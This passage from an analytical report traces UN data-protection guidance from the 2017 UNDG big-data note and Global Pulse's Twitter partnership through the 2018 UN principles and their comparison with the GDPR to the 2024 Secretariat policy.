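Global Pulse and Twitter announced a partnership on 23 September 2016, about six months before the first edition of the guidance note. According to the press release, *Twitter, UN Global Pulse announce data partnership* (United Nations, 2016), the partnership would give the UN access to Twitter's data tools so that its agencies could study public tweets on topics such as food prices, jobs and natural disasters. In its annual report, Global Pulse describes the agreement as giving the whole UN system access to Twitter's data and tools. Global Pulse was still looking for agencies to join projects it planned to test in 2017.

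The partners state in the press release that such arrangements protect "the privacy and safety of Twitter users", but they do not explain how. Neither account gives the agreement's terms on retention or reuse, or mentions a risk assessment. A general agreement on access might not need a full assessment if each later project had its own, but neither account mentions a plan to assess projects individually.

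Applying the checklist to Global Pulse's work with tweets would probably have revealed several risks. In a 2016 project with UNHCR, Global Pulse analysed how refugees and host communities in Europe wrote about each other in English, Greek, Arabic and Farsi. It also examined whether people linked that year's attacks in Nice, Munich and Berlin to the arrival of refugees, and UNHCR used the findings to plan its public communication. Global Pulse's slides show a related application that detects and classifies xenophobic tweets along possible routes through Europe. Global Pulse also had a tool that looked up Twitter users' names and profile pictures to help separate data by sex.

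The 2019 checklist classifies user names and gender as data that can directly identify people, and political opinions and data on people at risk of harm as sensitive. A project of this kind would therefore have at least two answers that indicate risk, even though the tweets were public. UNHCR's purpose was to protect refugees, which counts in the project's favour, but the same analysis could help someone who wanted to find them.

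### Use by others and effect on projects

CGIAR, an international agricultural research partnership, lists UN Global Pulse's *Data Innovation Risk Assessment Tool* as a suggested resource in its Responsible Data Guidelines. The UN humanitarian coordination office's Centre for Humanitarian Data also included the tool, alongside templates from the Red Cross movement, in its guidance for relief organisations, *Data Impact Assessments* (2020). Global Pulse collaborated on this guidance, as did Privacy International, which had criticised Global Pulse's principles as insufficient. Neither recommendation shows how many organisations have completed an assessment. The Centre found 22 approaches in a review of 55 guidance documents and wrote that organisations often overlook such assessments.

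The 2020 guidance describes one project that changed after an assessment. Global Pulse was using satellite images and neural networks to map structures in refugee settlements. The team recognised that the maps could show attackers where vulnerable people lived, and that errors by the algorithm could leave some groups without aid. It reviewed data security and retention, arranged training for staff, and limited what it would release publicly. It also reassessed the risks as the technology and data sources changed.

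The limits on publication were a real change because they kept information from people who might misuse it. But this is a single case, and Global Pulse applied its own tool and then helped write the guidance that reported the result. A careful team might have taken the same precautions without a formal assessment. The guidance recommends cancelling a project when the harm is unacceptable and nothing can reduce it, but it gives no example of an assessment that led an organisation to do so.

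The Centre also advises organisations to define the possible outcomes of an assessment, and what will follow from each, before they begin. This would make it harder for a team to lower its standards once it wanted a project to go ahead. The Centre recommends sharing the results as far as confidentiality allows, which would let outsiders see how often assessments stop or change projects.

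## The 2018 UN principles and the note's later standing

The guidance note covered one kind of data in one part of the UN's work. When it appeared, Global Pulse was already co-chairing the UN Privacy Policy Group, which was to develop a data privacy framework for the whole UN system. Global Pulse had organised the group in September 2016 with the UN's Office of Information and Communications Technology. The group's *List of member organizations* has 30 entries, including UNHCR, the World Food Programme, the World Bank, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's peacekeeping department. Global Pulse was also a member and ran the secretariat.

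### Adoption and the talks with the European Union

In April 2018 the High-Level Committee on Management (HLCM), where UN organisations agree on common management policies, decided to work with the group on high-level principles. The committee is part of the board of agency heads, known as both UNSCEB and UN CEB. According to UN CEB's *Personal Data Protection and Privacy*, the group's member organisations endorsed the principles unanimously, and the HLCM adopted them on 11 October 2018.

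European law gave the committee a further reason to act. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which began to apply in May 2018, allows transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU, or to international organisations, only under certain conditions. A European phone company or charity that wanted to share personal data with a UN agency therefore had to consider whether it could meet those conditions. The UN's chief lawyer was discussing the regulation with the EU, and the committee's chair, Jan Beagle, said that common principles would make these talks much easier. According to UN CEB's *Conclusions of the High-level Committee on Management at its thirty-sixth session* (2018), adopting the principles would "send a strong signal to the European Union", as well as to governments, vendors and the UN's partners.

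The committee described the principles as a first step and as the minimum standard of protection across the UN system, but the text only encourages organisations to adhere to them and does not contain the word "must". Milena Grecuccio, who contributed for the UN's computing centre, told UNICC (2019) that the principles were a step towards "a UN data protection legal framework", which implies that the UN did not yet have one.

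### The ten principles and the note

The 2018 principles are much shorter than the note but apply to far more data, including staff files and the registers of refugees and food aid recipients that the note mostly left to each agency.

| Subject | Guidance note, 2017 | UN principles, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Big data that companies share with UNDG members | All personal data that UN organisations process |
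| Legitimate bases | Consent; law; mandate; vital or best interest of a person or group | Consent; best interests of the person; mandate; another legal basis the organisation identifies |
| Purpose | Incompatible use needs a legitimate and fair basis | No incompatible use |
| Risk assessment | Before a new or substantially changed use | Throughout the processing |
| Sensitive data | Eleven categories, with stricter protection | No list; caution with data on vulnerable people |
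| Group harm | Part of every assessment | Principles may serve as a benchmark for non-personal data that puts groups at risk |
| Openness | Public notice of data use and algorithms; open data where possible | Information for the people concerned, including how to request access, correction or deletion |
| Accountability | Mechanisms to monitor compliance | Adequate policies and mechanisms |

The 2018 rule on purpose covers only the purposes that the UN organisation has specified, although it looks stricter than the note's. A health agency that obtains billing records and states that it wants them to study an epidemic has satisfied the rule, whatever the phone company's customers expected. The note at least raised the question of why the company had collected the data, though unclearly.

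The best-interests ground is narrower in the 2018 principles because it no longer covers groups. A study of travel between districts does little for an individual phone customer, so a UN agency would have to rely on its mandate instead, which it can nearly always do.

For the people whose data is processed, the biggest improvement in the 2018 principles was in transparency. The note gave them no way to see or correct their data. Under the 2018 principles, organisations should explain how to request access or correction, unless doing so would frustrate the purpose of the processing, but they are not obliged to grant the request.

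The shorter 2018 principles also leave out much of the note's practical advice, so the note is still more useful to an analyst working with phone records, for example. The principles don't cover re-identification, biased data or decisions made by algorithms, and they mention risk assessment only in the introduction, without giving a method.

### Data coming in and data going out

The note's due diligence mainly concerns data that UN organisations receive from companies, while the 2018 rule on transfers concerns personal data that they pass to third parties. The rule allows a UN organisation to transfer the data if it "satisfies itself" that the recipient will protect the data appropriately.

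A relief agency that pays aid through mobile phones could need both rules. When an operator gives the agency call records to show where displaced people have gone, the agency should check how the operator obtained the records. It should also check how a bank will protect the list of aid recipients it sends there for payment. Under the 2018 principles alone, the agency would have no specific duty to ask the operator about its customers' consent.

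### National law and UN immunity

The UNDG Guidance Note states that data use should comply with applicable laws, "including data privacy and data protection laws". The 2018 principles do not call for this, and their introduction instead ends with a clause preserving the privileges and immunities of UN organisations.

The UN's legal immunities prevent individual governments from controlling its work. Under a 1946 convention, national courts cannot hear a case against the UN unless the UN waives its immunity, and national authorities may not search its premises or seize its documents. A 1947 convention gives similar protection to specialised agencies such as the WHO. A data protection regulator therefore cannot inspect a UN agency's servers or fine the agency as it could a phone company.

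Immunity can protect privacy, for example when a government wants a list of refugees who have fled it. But it also means that a refugee whose data an agency has leaked usually cannot sue the agency in a national court. This makes the UN's internal rules more important, because they may be the only ones a person can rely on.

The note and the principles may be consistent. The note refers to "applicable" laws, and a UN lawyer could argue that a national data protection law does not apply to an organisation with legal immunity. A company might reasonably read the same wording as a promise to follow local law. The 2018 clause removes that ambiguity, and the UN Development Programme makes a similar reservation in its *Personal Data Protection and Privacy Policy*.

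Immunity does not extend to the companies that supply data, so it would not have protected the phone operators that feared penalties during the Ebola outbreak.

### How closely the principles match the GDPR

A UNDP compendium on data protection contains the claim that every 2018 principle has a counterpart in Article 5 of the GDPR, the article that sets out the regulation's basic principles. This is true of nine of the ten:

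- Fair and legitimate processing and transparency match the European Union's requirement of lawful, fair and transparent processing.
- Purpose specification, proportionality, retention and accuracy each match a separate requirement.
- Confidentiality and security share one.
- Accountability matches the article's second paragraph.

The principle on transfers is the exception, because Article 5 of the GDPR has no rule on sending data abroad or to third parties. The GDPR regulates international transfers in a separate chapter that begins with Article 44.

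Even the nine matches are not exact. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, whereas under the 2018 principles a UN organisation should merely have adequate policies and mechanisms. The GDPR is looser in one respect, because it treats further use of data for statistics or scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. The 2018 principles have no such exception. The larger difference is that regulators and courts enforce the GDPR.

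### Whether only identifiable data needs protection

Samarajiva, the advisory group member who had complained about European attitudes to privacy, also argued that personally identifiable information is a long-established category and the only one that needs "hard protection". He made this argument in LIRNEasia's *Personally Identifiable Information is perfectly adequate* (2017), posted on 16 April, the day before the advisory group and the UN Privacy Policy Group began a two-day joint session. He suspected that concern about "collective privacy" lay behind the new category of sensitive data, and he considered this unjustified. He called this his starting position and said the discussion might change his mind.

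His view has some merit. The note's category of sensitive data is so broad that it could cover almost every dataset from a war or an epidemic. Staff who have to treat everything as sensitive get little help in deciding what to protect first.

On its web page about big data, the United Nations gives two reasons for wider protection. People's patterns of behaviour are unique, so removing names may not protect them, and combining datasets can re-identify groups as well as individuals. Samarajiva could accept the first point without changing his position, because records that can be traced to a person are still identifiable information. The second is harder for him to answer, because authorities can punish a group, such as the protesters' village in Global Pulse's example, without identifying anyone in it. If that is a problem of ethics or discrimination instead of privacy, some other rule has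 to deal with it.

UN organisations have not settled whether their data protection rules should cover groups. The 2018 principles fall between Samarajiva's position and the note's. They have no category of sensitive data, and they make extending protection to groups optional. UNDP's policy excludes data that can identify a group but not an individual, although it allows for other UNDP rules to cover such data. The UN Secretariat later chose to include such data in its policy.

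### The 2019 expert group and the COVID-19 statement

Global Pulse replaced its earlier principles with a list of 13 that combines the note and the 2018 text. In 2019 it also expanded the advisory group into an Expert Group on Governance of Data and AI. According to LIRNEasia's *Chair reappointed to UN Global Pulse Expert Group on Governance of Data* (2019), the aim was to give more attention to AI ethics and human rights as new technologies spread. The group first met in Geneva from 13 to 15 November, and Samarajiva remained a member.

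A year later, the pandemic created the situation for which the note's appendix had suggested using phone data. UN organisations wanted to use data on people's movements to monitor the spread of COVID-19, and they asked for guidance on doing so without violating privacy. According to the page for the United Nations' *Joint Statement on Data Protection and Privacy in Response to COVID-19* (2020), the UN Privacy Policy Group drafted the statement and the organisations issued it on 19 November 2020.

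The United Nations' *Joint Statement on Data Protection and Privacy in the COVID-19 Response* lists 16 supporters, including WHO, UNICEF and the World Food Programme. They wanted data use to be lawful, limited in scope and time, and necessary and proportionate to a purpose connected with the pandemic. They also wanted organisations to judge any exchange of data by due diligence and risk assessments, and to stop using the data once the need had passed. They were particularly worried that emergency measures such as digital contact tracing would become standard practice.

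Due diligence and risk assessments are central to the guidance note, and it covers phone and banking data. Yet the signatories cited the 2018 principles and not the note. They may have preferred the text with the wider scope, since contact tracing also involves data that UN bodies or governments collect themselves. The statement is less specific than the note, with no test for deciding when a use is proportionate and no deadline for reviewing a project. It came eight months after the WHO declared a pandemic, so agencies had to make many of their early decisions without it.

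### The Secretariat's 2024 policy

The *Data protection and privacy policy for the Secretariat* (United Nations, 2024) turned the 2018 principles into binding rules for the departments and offices under the Secretary-General. António Guterres issued it as a Secretary-General's bulletin on 13 March 2024, and it took effect that day. It does not bind separately governed organisations such as WHO, UNICEF and the World Food Programme, though the Secretariat intends it as a basis for harmonising their policies. It should bind Global Pulse, which the UN Privacy Policy Group lists as part of the Secretary-General's executive office.

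The head of each office is normally its "data steward" and has to review all its activities at least once every three years to establish what data they use and why. The steward must also carry out a data impact assessment if the work involves any of the following:

- sensitive personal data;
- non-personal data that could put people or groups at risk because of its context;
- large amounts of personal data;
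- significant merging or matching of several datasets;
- automated decisions that significantly affect people;
- artificial intelligence, blockchain or similar new technologies;
- any other serious risk of harm.

A study of call records in an epidemic would need an assessment because it would use so much personal data. It might still need one if the records were reduced to counts of travellers between districts, since the counts could endanger a minority living in one of the districts. Such assessments were optional in 2018, and the United Nations went further than Samarajiva wanted by making them mandatory. The assessment should cover harm to groups and the option of not using the data.

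The steward makes the decision, but may consult a Chief Data Protection and Privacy Officer. The officer can review any use of data, monitors compliance and reports directly to the Secretary-General. Internal auditors may also examine an office's practices. This arrangement comes closer than anything in the note to the supervisory authority that the 1990 guidelines called for. However, the officer is not fully independent, because the Secretary-General appoints them and receives their reports.

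Individuals can ask the Secretariat whether it holds data on them and can request a copy, a correction, deletion or an end to the processing. The steward has wide discretion to refuse, for example if a request would be too onerous or would impair a UN mandate. In most cases the person then has 30 days to ask for a review by a committee of UN staff. The committee makes a recommendation, and the under-secretary-general for management makes the final decision. Someone who is not a staff member can challenge that decision only through whatever dispute procedure a contract or a separate UN instruction provides.

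These procedures suit a consultant or an aid recipient who knows that the UN holds a file on them. A phone customer may never have heard of the project, but would have to explain why they believe the Secretariat has their records. The policy also asks stewards to make general information available about their data and its sources, but they can withhold it if disclosure would defeat the purpose of the work.

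The Secretariat's legal bases are somewhat tighter than the note's. Processing must be "necessary" to perform a mandate, whereas the note required only that it further one. But the last of the seven bases, an "overriding legitimate interest of the United Nations", restores much of the flexibility. The rule on algorithms is weaker. The UNDG advised against automated decisions likely to have any impact on people, while the Secretariat permits even those with significant effects after an assessment.

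### The note's present status

The 2024 policy does not mention the guidance note. The UNDG's resource page still dates the note November 2017 and shows no revision, although the UNDG had called it a living document. There is no sign that the UN has formally withdrawn or replaced it. Newer UN work on data has a different focus. IISD's *Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels Established* describes a forum of 27 states and 27 non-state members that grew out of the 2024 Summit of the Future. The General Assembly asked the group to hold a broad dialogue on data governance for development, not to revise the note.

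For Secretariat offices, the binding policy now matters more than the note. Agencies outside the Secretariat still have the note as approved guidance, alongside the 2018 principles and any policies of their own. It remains useful to them for questions the principles leave out, such as how to check a company's right to share its customers' data or who should be allowed to analyse de-identified records. The number of agencies that still use it this way is unknown.
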